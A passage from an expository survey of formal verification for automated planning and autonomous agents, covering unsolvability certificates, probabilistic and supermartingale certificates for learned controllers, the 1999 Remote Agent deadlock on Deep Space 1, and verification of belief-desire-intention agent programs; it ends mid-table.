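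Few planners could be verified this way. Nicodemus (2026) notes in *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4* that the best planners are hard to formalise, that verified versions run more slowly, and that any change to the code requires a change to the proof. Abdulaziz and Lammich cite a verified model checker that was about 400 times slower than SPIN.

### Checking each answer instead

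The alternative is to leave the planner unverified and have it output each answer with a certificate that a small independent program checks. If the answer is "yes, a plan exists", the certificate is the plan itself.

For the answer "no", Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, proposed certificates based on an invariant. In its simplest form, the certificate is a set S of states with three properties:

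1. S contains the initial state.
2. S contains no goal state.
3. No action leads from a state in S to a state outside S.

Every run starts in S and stays there, so no run reaches the goal. Conversely, every unsolvable problem has a certificate, because the set of all its reachable states has the three properties.

S may be huge, but the planner can describe it with a formula, as in symbolic model checking. Suppose the robot with 300 facts starts in Stairwell, and the formula is "the robot is in Stairwell, and not in Depot, Corridor or Office". The checker goes through the actions and finds that every action that moves the robot requires it to be in one of the other three places, while opening doors or calling lifts doesn't change where it is. The formula has to rule out the other places because "the robot is in Stairwell" alone would include impossible states in which the robot is also in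 Office, and these count as goal states.

For several standard ways of writing such formulas, checking takes time polynomial in the size of the certificate and the problem. Eriksson and colleagues extended a planner to produce certificates and found the overhead tolerable and the checking feasible in practice.

A certificate of unsolvability can be exponentially long, and a better format is unlikely to prevent this. If every unsolvable planning problem had a short certificate that a program could check quickly, unsolvability would belong to NP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have such certificates. Unsolvability is also PSPACE-complete, so NP would equal PSPACE, which hardly any researchers expect.

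Planners often combine several methods for recognising hopeless states, and these may need different kinds of formula. So in 2018 Eriksson and colleagues developed a more flexible proof system, which builds up sets of dead states, meaning states that no plan passes through. Under one of its rules, if a set S contains no goal state and every action from S leads back into S or to a state already known to be dead, then all of S is dead. If the initial state is shown to be dead, the problem is unsolvable.

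*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) extends the invariant to pairs of a state and the cost of reaching it. The resulting certificate shows that no plan costs less than a given amount B, so any plan that costs exactly B is optimal.

A checker with a bug can accept a false certificate. While formalising the 2018 proof system, Nicodemus found a critical bug in Helve, its C++ checker. One rule requires that one set of actions be contained in another. Helve looked up the second set twice and compared it with itself, so it accepted every such claim, including the claim that the set of all actions is contained in the empty set. A proof can use that false claim to treat a problem as having no actions. No other state can then be reached from the initial state, so any problem that doesn't start at its goal appears unsolvable. Helve rejects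 the simplest proof of this kind for an unrelated reason, but Nicodemus notes that someone could adapt the proof to make Helve accept specific solvable problems as unsolvable.

Nicodemus proved the proof system sound and complete in Lean, but as of the thesis in January 2026, the new checker could not yet process real certificates. The page for the *Formally Verified Validator for Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning* on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, now describes the checker as implemented and verified.

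### An unverified search between two verified programs

Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, combine the two approaches for problems whose actions have durations.

1. A verified program translates the planning problem into timed automata, which are transition systems with clocks.
2. An unverified model checker searches for a run that reaches the goal. If it finds none, it writes a certificate.
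3. A verified checker examines the certificate.

Wang and Abdulaziz proved that every valid plan corresponds to a run of the automata that reaches the goal, so if there is no such run, there is no plan. The model checker can crash or produce a faulty certificate, but it cannot cause a false "unsolvable" result. Claude models wrote over 99% of the 15,800 lines that extend the proof to numeric quantities, and Isabelle's kernel checked them like any other proof.

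The system proved 75 of 397 test problems unsolvable. Five unverified alternatives proved between 2 and 146. All of them had trouble with a problem about mending fuses in a dark cellar, where a match burns long enough for at most two repairs. A person can see that one match is not enough for three fuses, but none of the tools counts matches and fuses, so they have to explore the orders in which the agent could mend the fuses.

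### Slow searches and wrong descriptions

On the other 322 problems, Wang and Abdulaziz's system gave no verdict. It reached the 30-minute time limit on 176 and the 48-gigabyte memory limit on 135, and on 11 it crashed or ended without a result. These failures don't contradict anything they proved, because a proof that "unsolvable" is always correct doesn't limit how long the system takes to reach that answer. Proving that a planner stops doesn't help a robot waiting for a plan either, if the only known limit on the search is exponential. Certificates don't shorten the search, since the planner has to finish before there is anything to check.

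Both methods also assume that the problem description is accurate and complete. If the description omits the fact that the office door locks at six, a verified validator will accept a plan that fails in the evening. If it omits the porter who could carry the robot up from the stairwell, a checker will correctly certify that the described problem has no plan, even though the real one does. This assumption matters even more when a language model has written the description.

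Errors can also enter between the planning file and the proof. These files usually describe actions with placeholders, such as "drive from x to y", and a program called a grounder fills in the actual places. Abdulaziz and Lammich's validator fills them in with verified code, but its parser is unverified. Wang and Abdulaziz's grounder is also unverified, so if it drops an action by mistake, the system may certify that a solvable problem has no plan.

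## Probability: retries, random outcomes and learned controllers

A fairness assumption guarantees only that a door that can open will eventually open. It doesn't distinguish a door that opens on half the tries from one that opens once a year. If an engineer knows how likely each outcome is, a proof can also give the robot's chance of success and the average time it needs.

The usual model for this is a Markov decision process, or MDP. For every state and every action available there, it gives the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, whatever happened earlier. A policy fixes the actions and so turns the MDP into a Markov chain, in which chance alone determines the next step. An engineer may want to know three things about it:

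- The reachability probability is the probability that a run reaches the goal.
- The system terminates almost surely if its runs end with probability 1. Endless runs may remain possible, like a coin that comes up tails forever, but their total probability is 0.
- The expected running time is the average number of steps before a run ends. It is infinite if a run has any positive chance of never ending, and sometimes even if it has none.

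### The equations behind a probabilistic model checker

Suppose that each push at the office door opens it with probability 0.2, leaves it shut with probability 0.79 and jams it for good with probability 0.01. Let p be the probability that a robot in Corridor reaches the office by pushing. It gets in at once with probability 0.2, and with probability 0.79 it is back where it started. So

p = 0.2 + 0.79p, which gives p = 20/21, or about 95.2%.

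In general, p(s) is 1 if s is a goal state and 0 if no path leads from s to the goal. For every other state,

p(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · p(s′),

where P(s, s′) is the probability of a step from s to s′ and the sum runs over all next states. The expected number of steps e(s) is 0 where the run ends, and elsewhere

e(s) = 1 + Σ P(s, s′) · e(s′).

If the robot switches itself off at a jammed door, the expected number of pushes e satisfies e = 1 + 0.79e, so e is about 4.8. The robot stops with probability 1, but nearly 5% of its runs end without a delivery.

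If the policy has not been chosen yet, the equation uses the action with the highest probability of success in each state. Suppose the robot can also call a porter, who comes with probability 0.9, and that it gives up if nobody comes. Then p is the larger of 0.2 + 0.79p and 0.9. The solution is still 20/21, or about 0.952, so the robot should push. If the porter came with probability 0.97, the robot should call.

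Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm solve these equations for large finite models. They first find the states that cannot reach the goal, because the equation for a jammed door is p(Jammed) = p(Jammed), which any number satisfies. They can then use linear programming or repeated substitution. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (Abate, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) gives the recursion for repeated substitution. The probability of reaching the target within t + 1 steps is 1 in the target. Elsewhere, it is the average, over the next states, of the probability of reaching the target within t steps. For the door, this gives 0.2, 0.358, 0.483 and so on, approaching 20/21.

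A program has to stop substituting at some point, and a careless stopping rule gives wrong answers. Suppose a door never jams but opens only once in ten million pushes. The first round raises p from 0 to 0.0000001. A program that stops when a round changes p by less than a millionth then reports a probability close to 0, although the true value is 1. A safer method also computes an upper bound and stops only when the two bounds are close.

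In a finite Markov chain, whether a run reaches the goal with probability 1 depends only on which steps are possible. Suppose the chain has n states and the goal can be reached from every state that a run may visit, as in a strong cyclic solution. Then from each of those states, the probability of reaching the goal within n steps is at least some q > 0. The probability of not having reached it after kn steps is at most (1 − q)ᵏ, which tends to 0 as k grows, and the expected number of steps is at most n/q. A finite chain that reaches its goal with probability 1 therefore also has a finite expected time.

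### Certain to end, after an infinite time on average

The last argument can fail when there are infinitely many states, because there may be no smallest q. Suppose a robot has a queue of parcels. Every minute, either it clears one parcel or one more arrives, with equal probability. It starts with one parcel and goes home when the queue is empty.

Let p be the probability that the queue ever becomes one parcel shorter than it is now. Half the time this happens in the first minute. Otherwise the queue is one longer, and it has to become one shorter twice. Hence

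p = ½ + ½p², so (p − 1)² = 0 and p = 1.

The robot goes home with probability 1. Let h be the expected number of minutes until the queue is one parcel shorter. The same reasoning gives

h = 1 + ½ · 2h = 1 + h,

which no finite number satisfies, so the expected time is infinite.

This process is the symmetric random walk, which Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) illustrate with a gambler who bets a dollar at a time on a fair coin. The gambler is certain to fall into debt, but the expected time until then is infinite.

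Half of the robot's shifts end after one minute. About 0.8% are still going after 10,000 minutes, and about 0.08% after a million. A tester who averages the measured times will get a finite number, but it depends mostly on how long the tester was prepared to wait.

A small bias changes the result. If the robot clears a parcel with probability 0.51 and receives one with probability 0.49, each parcel in the queue adds 50 minutes to the expected time. If the probabilities are swapped, the robot may never go home.

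### How far to trust retries

Many programs retry after a failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2, independently of the others, the program needs 1/0.2 = 5 attempts on average to succeed. The chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%.

Now suppose that one task in ten is impossible for the system, while the other nine succeed with probability 0.2 at each attempt.

| Attempts | Unfinished if every task is possible | Unfinished if one in ten is impossible |
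|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.8% | 39.5% |
| 10 | 10.7% | 19.7% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 11.0% |
| 50 | 0.001% | 10.0% |

In the right-hand column, 10% of tasks never finish, so the expected number of attempts for a randomly chosen task is infinite. A test of first attempts would hardly reveal the problem, since it would show a success rate of 18% instead of 20%. After 20 attempts, 11% of tasks remain unfinished, whereas an engineer who assumed every attempt had an 18% chance of success would expect 1.9%. By then, 91% of the unfinished tasks are impossible, so another attempt at a randomly chosen unfinished task succeeds less than 2% of the time.

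The guarantee therefore comes from independence, but a slightly weaker assumption is enough. If every attempt has at least a fixed chance δ > 0 of success, whatever happened before, then n attempts all fail with probability at most (1 − δ)ⁿ. A positive chance at every attempt isn't enough without this fixed minimum. If the first attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, the second with 1/9, the third with 1/16 and so on, half of all runs never succeed.

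### The 4/δ bound for a language model and a verifier

Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, apply this kind of calculation to a language model that writes code for a formal verifier to check. Their Markov chain has four stages in order: generating the code, compiling it, finding loop invariants, and getting a solver to complete the proof. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and a failed stage is tried again. They prove that the work reaches the state "Verified" with probability 1 and takes 4/δ attempts on average, because each of the four stages takes 1/δ attempts on average.

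The theorem is correct for this chain, except for its third part, a bound on long runs meant to help engineers set timeouts. In that part, the chance of needing more than k attempts is at most α(1 − δ)ᵏ, for a constant α specified in the proof. For δ = 0.5 and k = 10, the bound is 0.8%, but the true chance is 17.2%, the same as getting at most three heads in ten tosses of a fair coin. No constant α would fix the formula, because with four stages the true probability contains an extra factor that grows like k³. Timeouts set using the formula would be far too short.

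The experiments cannot show whether language models behave like the chain, because they used no language model or verifier. For each of nine values of δ from 0.1 to 0.9, Dantas and colleagues drew 10,000 sets of four random waiting times from the distribution that the theorem assumes and added up each set. All 90,000 trials took about a tenth of a second of processor time. For δ = 0.5, the average total was 8.012, against a prediction of 8. This agreement was expected because the samples came from the theorem's assumed distribution. The paper's abstract calls this "an extensive empirical campaign", but its limitations section leaves tests with real models to future work.

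A fixed positive δ is a strong assumption. Dantas and colleagues support it with published success rates between 0.36 and 0.88, but these are the shares of benchmark problems that systems solved. For example, Baldur and another prover, Thor, together proved 65.7% of the theorems in a benchmark. The system may be unable to prove some of the remaining theorems, so a second attempt at one of them wouldn't necessarily have a 65.7% chance of success.

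Results for RAINFALL, which asks a language model for ranking functions, suggest that the chance of success can vary widely between queries or programs. The first query was enough for 84% of the programs. If every query on every program had the same chance of success, six queries would leave about one program in 70,000 unproved, but RAINFALL left 7% unproved.

The chain also never moves backwards. In practice, a failed proof may reveal a mistake in the code, and the new code may not compile. The model leaves out such oscillation, although Dantas and colleagues mention it as a danger in their introduction. If every failure sent the work back to the first stage, the average number of attempts would rise from 8 to 30 for δ = 0.5, and from 13 to 175 for δ = 0.3. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that δ may drift, for example as the language model's context fills up, and propose watching the success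 rate and resetting the context when it drops. A reset may restore a δ that has fallen, but it can't help with a task for which δ was zero from the start.

### Ranking functions that fall on average

A robot that retries a door without limit has no ranking function, but if the door opens with a known probability, some measure of the state may fall on average. A ranking supermartingale is a function V that assigns a number of at least 0 to every state and satisfies

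E[V(next state)] ≤ V(s) − ε

for some fixed ε > 0 and every reachable state s in which the run has not ended. E stands for the expected value. (A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value.)

If such a V exists, the expected running time from s₀ is at most V(s₀)/ε. The proof is short.

1. Let T be the number of steps before the run ends. Every step before T lowers the expected value of V by at least ε.
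2. After n steps, the expected value of V is therefore at most V(s₀) − ε · E[min(T, n)].
3. V is never negative, so E[min(T, n)] ≤ V(s₀)/ε for every n, and hence E[T] ≤ V(s₀)/ε.

Suppose a door opens with probability 0.2 on each push and never jams. Let V be 5 in Corridor and 0 in Office. The expected value of V after a push from Corridor is 0.8 × 5 = 4, a drop of ε = 1. The bound on the average number of pushes is therefore 5/1 = 5, which is also the exact average.

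The symmetric random walk has no ranking supermartingale, because one would imply a finite expected time to finish. The queue's length, for instance, cannot serve as V because it stays the same on average. V must also never be negative. If parcels arrive slightly faster than the robot clears them, the negative of the queue's length falls on average at every step, but the queue may never become empty.

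### Arriving without an accident

Many controllers must reach a target and avoid something dangerous on the way. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a certificate for this, the reach-avoid supermartingale. Given a probability p < 1, it is a continuous function V that satisfies four conditions:

1. V is at least 0 everywhere.
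2. V is at most 1 in every initial state.
3. V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
4. In every state outside the target where V is at most 1/(1 − p), the expected next value of V is at most V − ε, for some fixed ε > 0.

If such a function exists, then with probability at least p the system reaches the target without first entering an unsafe state. A gambler who starts with one dollar, never borrows and plays only fair or unfavorable games has at most a 10% chance of ever holding ten dollars. Similarly, V starts at no more than 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/(1 − p) is at most 1 − p. Because V steadily falls in expectation, with probability 1 either the system reaches the target or V rises to that level.

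In the example of the door that may jam, Jammed is the unsafe state. For p = 0.95, 1/(1 − p) = 20. Let V be 0 in Office, 1 in Corridor and 20.5 in Jammed. A push from Corridor lowers the expected value of V from 1 to 0.79 × 1 + 0.01 × 20.5 = 0.995. All four conditions hold, so the robot gets in with probability at least 95%. The expected value falls whenever the value for Jammed is below 21, so certificates exist for every p below 20/21, which is the exact probability that the robot gets in.

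### Training a certificate together with a controller

For a robot arm or a pendulum, the state consists of real numbers such as angles and speeds, so we cannot write V as a short list. Žikelić and colleagues represent both the controller and V as neural networks. One program, the learner, trains the networks, and another, the verifier, checks the result.

1. The learner first trains the controller by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for reaching the target and penalises it for entering the unsafe region.
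2. It then trains V, with a penalty at each sample point where V violates one of the conditions. It can adjust the controller at the same time.
3. The verifier lays a grid over the state space and checks the conditions on the whole space, as described below.
4. If a check fails, the verifier returns the offending points. The learner adds them to its samples, the verifier makes the grid finer, and both try again.
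5. The loop ends when every check succeeds or the time runs out, in which case the answer is "unknown".

Step 3 has to cover infinitely many states with finitely many checks. This is possible because none of the functions can change arbitrarily fast. For each of them there is a Lipschitz constant L, such that moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most L · d. Call the constants L_f for the system's dynamics, L_π for the controller and L_V for the certificate. Every state lies within some distance τ of a grid point. Moving from the grid point to that state changes V by at most L_V · τ. It also changes the action by at most L_π · τ, so the next state moves by at most L_f · (1 + L_π) · τ, and V at the next state changes by at most L_V times that. The two changes to V add up to at most τ · K, where

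K = L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1).

If the expected value of V falls by more than τ · K at a grid point, it also falls at every nearby state. To check the conditions on initial and unsafe states, the verifier computes bounds on V over entire grid cells.

As with RAINFALL, the guarantee doesn't require trusting the learner, but it does depend on the equations of motion and the disturbance probabilities. If a pendulum faces stronger gusts than the model assumes, V may rise on average where it was proved to fall. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) addresses checking such certificates during a run.

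### How large the verified systems are

Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on three small tasks, using networks with two hidden layers of 128 units each and a three-hour limit. For comparison, they adapted an older certificate that proves only that the system reaches its target, then calculated a bound on accidents separately.

| Task | Probability proved, older certificate | Probability proved, reach-avoid certificate |
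|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Steering past two obstacles | no proof | 90.4% |

These are lower bounds, so the controllers may do better than the table indicates. But a proof that allows one failure in ten runs is weak for a machine that runs all day.

In a second experiment, the controllers received only a fifth of the initial training. With the controller fixed, the method found no certificate for any of the three tasks. When it could also adjust the controller, it proved 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for the obstacles, but still failed on the pendulum. The loop can therefore repair some controllers, but it needs a reasonable one to start from.

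The size of the grid is the main obstacle to larger systems. With 100 points along each dimension, a two-dimensional system needs 10,000 points and a six-dimensional one needs a trillion. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) describes a verifier that refines the grid only around points where a condition fails. In that paper, the network learns the logarithm of the certificate. For p = 0.999999, the certificate has to reach a million in unsafe states, but its logarithm only has to reach about 14.

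A physical system also moves between the time steps of a discrete-time model. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, extended the method to continuous time for a fixed controller, with separate bounds on the probability of reaching the target safely and of then staying there. According to *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), their examples are still two-dimensional. The same paper describes an alternative that checks randomly sampled states. This alternative scales better, but it guarantees only with high confidence that the conditions hold everywhere outside a small region, which it doesn't locate.

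### Certificates for tasks that never end

A robot that serves an office all day needs a guarantee such as G(request → F response), which reach-avoid certificates do not cover. This is an ω-regular property, as is every property that the temporal logic used so far can express. In the spring of 2025, two groups published certificates that bound the probability that any given ω-regular property holds, and each group described its certificates as the first.

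*Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) splits the proof in two. One function shows that the system stays inside some region forever with probability at least p. A second shows that, if it stays there, it satisfies the required property with probability 1. The paper illustrates this with a random walk that goes up with probability 0.51 and down with probability 0.49, like a queue that grows slightly faster than the robot can clear it. Starting from 10, the walk eventually reaches 0 with probability (49/51)¹⁰, or about 67%. With the region from 0 to 49, the certificate proves a probability of at least 62%. Extending the region to 99 raises this bound to 66%, and larger regions bring it arbitrarily close to the true value.

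*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) instead combines the system with a small automaton that tracks progress on the property, and proves that the automaton visits its accepting states infinitely often. Both groups' tools search for polynomial certificates and controllers. Henzinger and colleagues tested theirs on random walks. Neither result yet extends to the kind of neural controllers Žikelić and colleagues verified.

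A property can hold even when no certificate for it exists, as the symmetric random walk showed for ranking supermartingales. In May 2026, Abate and Ichtchenko gave rules without this gap for systems whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If such a system satisfies an ω-regular property with probability 1, a certificate exists. If the probability is lower, certificates exist for bounds arbitrarily close to it. In their casino example, a gambler in debt plays with a coin biased against them and so may never get out. The rules cover the claim that every gambler eventually falls into debt for good. They guarantee that a certificate exists but give no general way to find it.

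Reinforcement learning may already produce suitable candidates for certificates. Many of its methods estimate a value function, the total reward that a policy can expect from each state, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that a suitable reward turns this function into a certificate. For the door that never jams, a reward of 1 for every step spent in Office and γ = 0.9 give a value of 10 in Office and about 6.43 in Corridor. Subtracting both from 10 gives 0 for Office and 3.57 for Corridor. A push lowers the Corridor number by 0.714 on average, and 3.57/0.714 is again the exact average of 5 pushes.

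The theorem assumes that the policy succeeds with probability 1 and that its expected time is at most H. Nobody knows in advance whether a newly trained controller meets these conditions, so the candidate still needs checking. The check could be delicate because the theorem guarantees a fall of only (1 − γ)γᴴ⁻¹ at each step. For γ = 0.9 and H = 200, that is less than one ten-billionth, and a small error in a learned value function could hide it. Abate, Contro and colleagues have so far tested the idea only on finite grid worlds, where they computed the value functions by solving equations and confirmed the probabilities with PRISM.

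## Plan execution software: the Remote Agent and agent programs

The proofs so far have treated a controller as a program that does one thing at a time. Software that executes plans on real machines usually runs several tasks at once, and these tasks can block each other even when the plan is correct. Suppose the delivery robot's plan is to clamp the parcel, drive out and enter the office, and it has one task for driving and another for the clamp. The driving task locks the wheels, sends the message "wheels locked" and waits for the reply "parcel clamped". If the clamp task misses the first message, it keeps waiting for it and never closes the clamp, so both tasks wait forever, which is called a deadlock.

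An AI system controlling a NASA spacecraft stalled in this way in 1999. Two years earlier, researchers had found the same kind of error in another part of its software.

### The Remote Agent and its Executive

NASA's Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory developed the Remote Agent to control a spacecraft without step-by-step commands from the ground. It flew as an experiment on Deep Space 1, a probe NASA launched in October 1998. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe its three parts in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. A planner turns mission goals into a plan, a program called the Executive carries out the plan, and another called Livingstone diagnoses faults and suggests repairs.

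The Executive runs many tasks at the same time, and one may need the camera on while another needs it off. To prevent conflicts, a task has to lock any property it needs to control, such as "the camera is on", in a shared lock table. A separate database records what is currently true on board. If a locked property fails unexpectedly, the table and the database no longer match, and the Executive's daemon, a background task, has to interrupt every task that depends on that property. The daemon sleeps until the table or the database changes.

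### What SPIN found in 1997

In April and May 1997, while the Remote Agent was still in development, Havelund and colleagues checked part of the Executive with the model checker SPIN. They translated about 3,000 lines of LISP by hand into a 500-line model in PROMELA, SPIN's input language. The model kept the operations on the lock table, left out most other details, and allowed only a few tasks and properties so that the number of states stayed small. They checked two claims:

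- The release property: a task releases all its locks before it terminates.
- The abort property: if the database contradicts an entry in the lock table, all tasks that rely on that lock will terminate, either by themselves or because the daemon aborts them.

To check the release property, the researchers put an assertion at the end of each task that fails if the task still holds a lock. This is a safety property, and a task that never ends satisfies it because it never reaches the assertion. The abort property is a request-and-response liveness property, G(property broken → F tasks informed), which means that whenever the property is broken, the tasks are eventually informed.

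The check revealed five errors. One violated the release property, three violated the abort property, and the fifth made some code run twice, which was inefficient but harmless. In the first error, the daemon could interrupt a task just as it was about to release a lock, so the task ended with the lock still in place. The programmers had protected all the code against such interruptions except the lines that released the lock.

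One of the three errors that violated the abort property was in the daemon. The daemon has a counter that goes up with every change, so it can detect changes that happened while it was busy. SPIN produced the following counterexample.

1. The daemon compares the lock table with the database and finds no disagreement.
2. It looks at the counter, which has not changed since last time, so it is due to go to sleep.
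3. Before it does, a property fails on board. The counter goes up and a wake-up signal goes out, but the daemon is still awake, so the signal has no effect.
4. The daemon goes to sleep, because it has already passed the test in step 2.

Unless something else changes later, the daemon never wakes up to notify the affected tasks of the failure. Havelund and colleagues suggested putting the test and the wait inside a critical section, a stretch of code that no other task can interrupt.

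SPIN typically explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states, depending on the version of the model, and took between half a second and 20 seconds. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, and the verification took about one more week. The Remote Agent's programmers said the effort had found a major design flaw and errors they would probably have missed otherwise.

### Why testing rarely finds such errors

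The daemon's error appears only if another task acts between two particular steps. Two tasks of 20 steps each can interleave in about 138 billion ways, and a tester normally can't control which one occurs. A model checker doesn't have to go through every order, because many orders pass through the same states. If the tasks share no data, there are only 21 × 21 = 441 combinations of positions in the two programs. Shared data adds states, but usually far fewer than the number of orders.

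According to Nayak, Bernard and colleagues in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, the Remote Agent team found and fixed more than 800 bugs in six months on their simplest test computers, but could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of the most realistic testbeds.

Testing suited the planner better than the Executive because the team could choose the planner's inputs. Early in 1999 they found that the planner, though working correctly, sometimes failed to find a plan within its time limit. They had just compressed a six-day scenario into two days, which left less slack between activities and forced the planner to backtrack more. They identified 25 times at which a new plan would have to take a different shape, and tested 88 starting times at, near or between them. These tests revealed two more bugs. The team concluded that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5%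 of possible starting times, and prepared a procedure for that case. They had no similar list of critical times for testing the timing of the Executive's tasks.

### The deadlock in flight

On 17 May 1999, at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time, a signal confirmed that the Remote Agent had taken control of Deep Space 1. It planned, photographed asteroids for navigation, dealt with a simulated camera fault and started the ion engine. At about seven the next morning, the ground team saw that it had not sent the expected command to stop the engine. The Executive had stopped making progress on the plan, although the spacecraft was healthy and the rest of the Remote Agent was still working. The team used the Executive's low-level commands to collect information and then ended the experiment, which had achieved about 70% of its objectives.

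They found the cause by late afternoon. Two tasks in the Executive took turns, each waiting for a signal from the other. In simplified form, one of them ran this loop:

    repeat for ever:
        if the count of event A has not changed:
            wait for event A
        record the count of event A
        signal event B

The other task waited for event B and signalled event A. Suppose the first task finds the count of A unchanged, and then the other task signals A just before the first begins to wait. The first task misses the signal and goes to sleep. The other task finishes its round and waits for B, which only the first task can send.

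This is the same error as the daemon's, a test and a wait without a critical section around them. The outcome was worse because the only task that could send the missing signal was itself waiting, whereas any later change on board would have woken the daemon.

The error had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system-level testing on the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's flight testbed. Nayak and colleagues add that the tasks had gone through the same race thousands of times on the ground without a deadlock.

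### Why the patch stayed on the ground

The team quickly wrote a patch, but the managers of Deep Space 1 decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough. They also considered a second deadlock very unlikely. Instead, the team designed a new six-hour scenario for the remaining 30% of the objectives and tested it overnight. The Remote Agent ran it on Friday with the faulty code still in place. A separate problem in supporting software interrupted the start of the ion engine, but the deadlock did not recur, and the experiment met all its objectives.

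The refusal was in line with earlier decisions. Before the flight, a board of senior project members had reviewed 66 proposed changes to the Remote Agent and rejected 18, including six of the last ten. Every change altered software that had already passed several rounds of tests, and there was less and less time to repeat them. The managers' estimate of the risk was weaker evidence, because it relied on the same ground tests that had missed the error. They could accept that risk because a single command could switch the Remote Agent off and the team had prepared a procedure in case the deadlock returned.

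### A weekend with Java PathFinder

After the 1997 project, the Ames researchers built Java PathFinder to reduce the work of modelling. The original version translated Java programs into PROMELA so that SPIN could check them. On the Friday after the deadlock, the researchers tested whether their methods could find the error before the flight team returned on Monday.

One group read the Executive's source code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. On Saturday they passed these to a second group without saying where they thought the error was. The second group wrote a small Java model and, by Sunday morning, had used Java PathFinder and SPIN to find a deadlock, which was the same one that had occurred in flight.

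Once people had found the suspicious code, building the model took only about two hours, and the model checker then confirmed that the code could deadlock. The researchers already knew that an error existed and that it involved communication between a planner process and the Executive. Members of both groups also recognised the pattern from 1997. The result therefore does not show that the tool would have found the error in the whole Executive within a weekend.

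### How much the 1997 check covered

The 1997 check could not have caught the flight error, because the programmers wrote the faulty code after that project ended. The project was meant to evaluate the method, and the researchers were not asked to check the whole Executive and did not have the resources to do so. SPIN's search was exhaustive only for the states of a 500-line model.

The researchers also did not prove that this model preserved every error in the 3,000 lines of LISP code it represented. They simplified the code informally, without using a rule that keeps every run of the real program. Each error they found was real, but the code could have contained others that the model left out.

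The Java model was also simplified informally. In the real program the event counter can grow without limit, which would give SPIN infinitely many states, so the researchers made it return to 0 after 2. Three new events can then look like none, which could in principle cause a false alarm. The researchers later built a tool that replaces the counter with true-or-false facts, such as "the recorded count equals the current one", and automatically proves that the replacement is sound.

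The 1997 result was most useful as a description of a mistake to look for. It helped the researchers find the deadlock after the flight. It could also have helped before the flight if somebody had searched the newer code for a test followed by an unprotected wait, which would not have required a new model.

The case is strong evidence that model checking can find errors that extensive testing can miss and that matter in flight. A single case cannot show how often this happens, or whether 12 person-weeks of modelling usually finds more errors than the same amount of extra testing. Havelund and colleagues were also reporting on tools they had built.

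Later work has continued to automate the translation. In *Model Checking for Formal Verification of Space Systems*, Kurowski, Babski and colleagues describe a project with the European Space Agency that translates engineers' existing design models into PROMELA.

### Programs with beliefs, desires and intentions

Some agents choose what to do next by running a program written in a language designed for that purpose. Many of these languages follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. A belief is a statement about the world stored in the program's memory, such as "thruster x is broken", and it may be false. Desires are the agent's long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. The programmer writes plans that specify what the agent should do when it has certain beliefs and goals.

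Bordini, Fisher, Wooldridge and Visser, who had also taken part in the Remote Agent analysis, did early work on checking such programs. The early approach, described in *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016), translated programs in the BDI language AgentSpeak into PROMELA for SPIN, or into Java for Java PathFinder. Later tools check the agent program directly. One is Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), which Dennis, Fisher and colleagues use in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013). It runs programs in the language GWENDOLEN on a special version of the Java virtual machine, which can return to earlier points and explore every alternative. Nobody has to build a separate model of the agent, so the informal translation of 1997 is no longer needed.

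The checker still needs a model of the agent's surroundings, which Dennis and colleagues keep as simple as possible. Whenever the agent acts, the checker tries every combination of sensor reports and messages from a stated list. A proof therefore covers the agent's decisions for any sequence of these inputs, including sequences that could never occur.

One limitation is that AJPF's results are about the agent's beliefs and intentions. AJPF proves F B(good), "the agent eventually believes that something good has happened", rather than F good. Dennis and colleagues argue that nobody can fully verify a system together with the real world, and that a detailed model of the world hides assumptions from users. They prefer to prove a claim about the agent and then add each assumption about the world explicitly.

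They demonstrate this with a robot that searches a grid of nine squares for a person buried in rubble.

1. AJPF proves that if the robot never believes it sees the person, it eventually believes it has visited every square.
2. Assume that the robot always knows which square it is in, and that it believes it sees the person exactly when they are in the same square.
3. Assume also that the person does not move.
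4. Then the robot finds the person. Otherwise it would never believe that it sees them, so it would visit every square, including theirs, and would see them there.

Without the third assumption the proof fails, because a person who moves could always be in a different square from the robot.

AJPF cannot prove even the claim about belief for a second robot, which lifts rubble until its sensors report that the person is clear, because that report may never come. It can prove only that once this robot believes it knows where the person is, it will eventually intend to free them or believe they are free. The robot may then keep lifting forever, which would be a livelock.

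### Satellites in formation

Dennis and colleagues also checked software for controlling satellites in formation, which they had not originally written with verification in mind. A leader assigns each satellite a position. The satellite requests a plan to reach it, carries out the plan, and switches to a second fuel line if a thruster's first one breaks. The table shows some of their results, obtained on a laptop.

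| What AJPF proved | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
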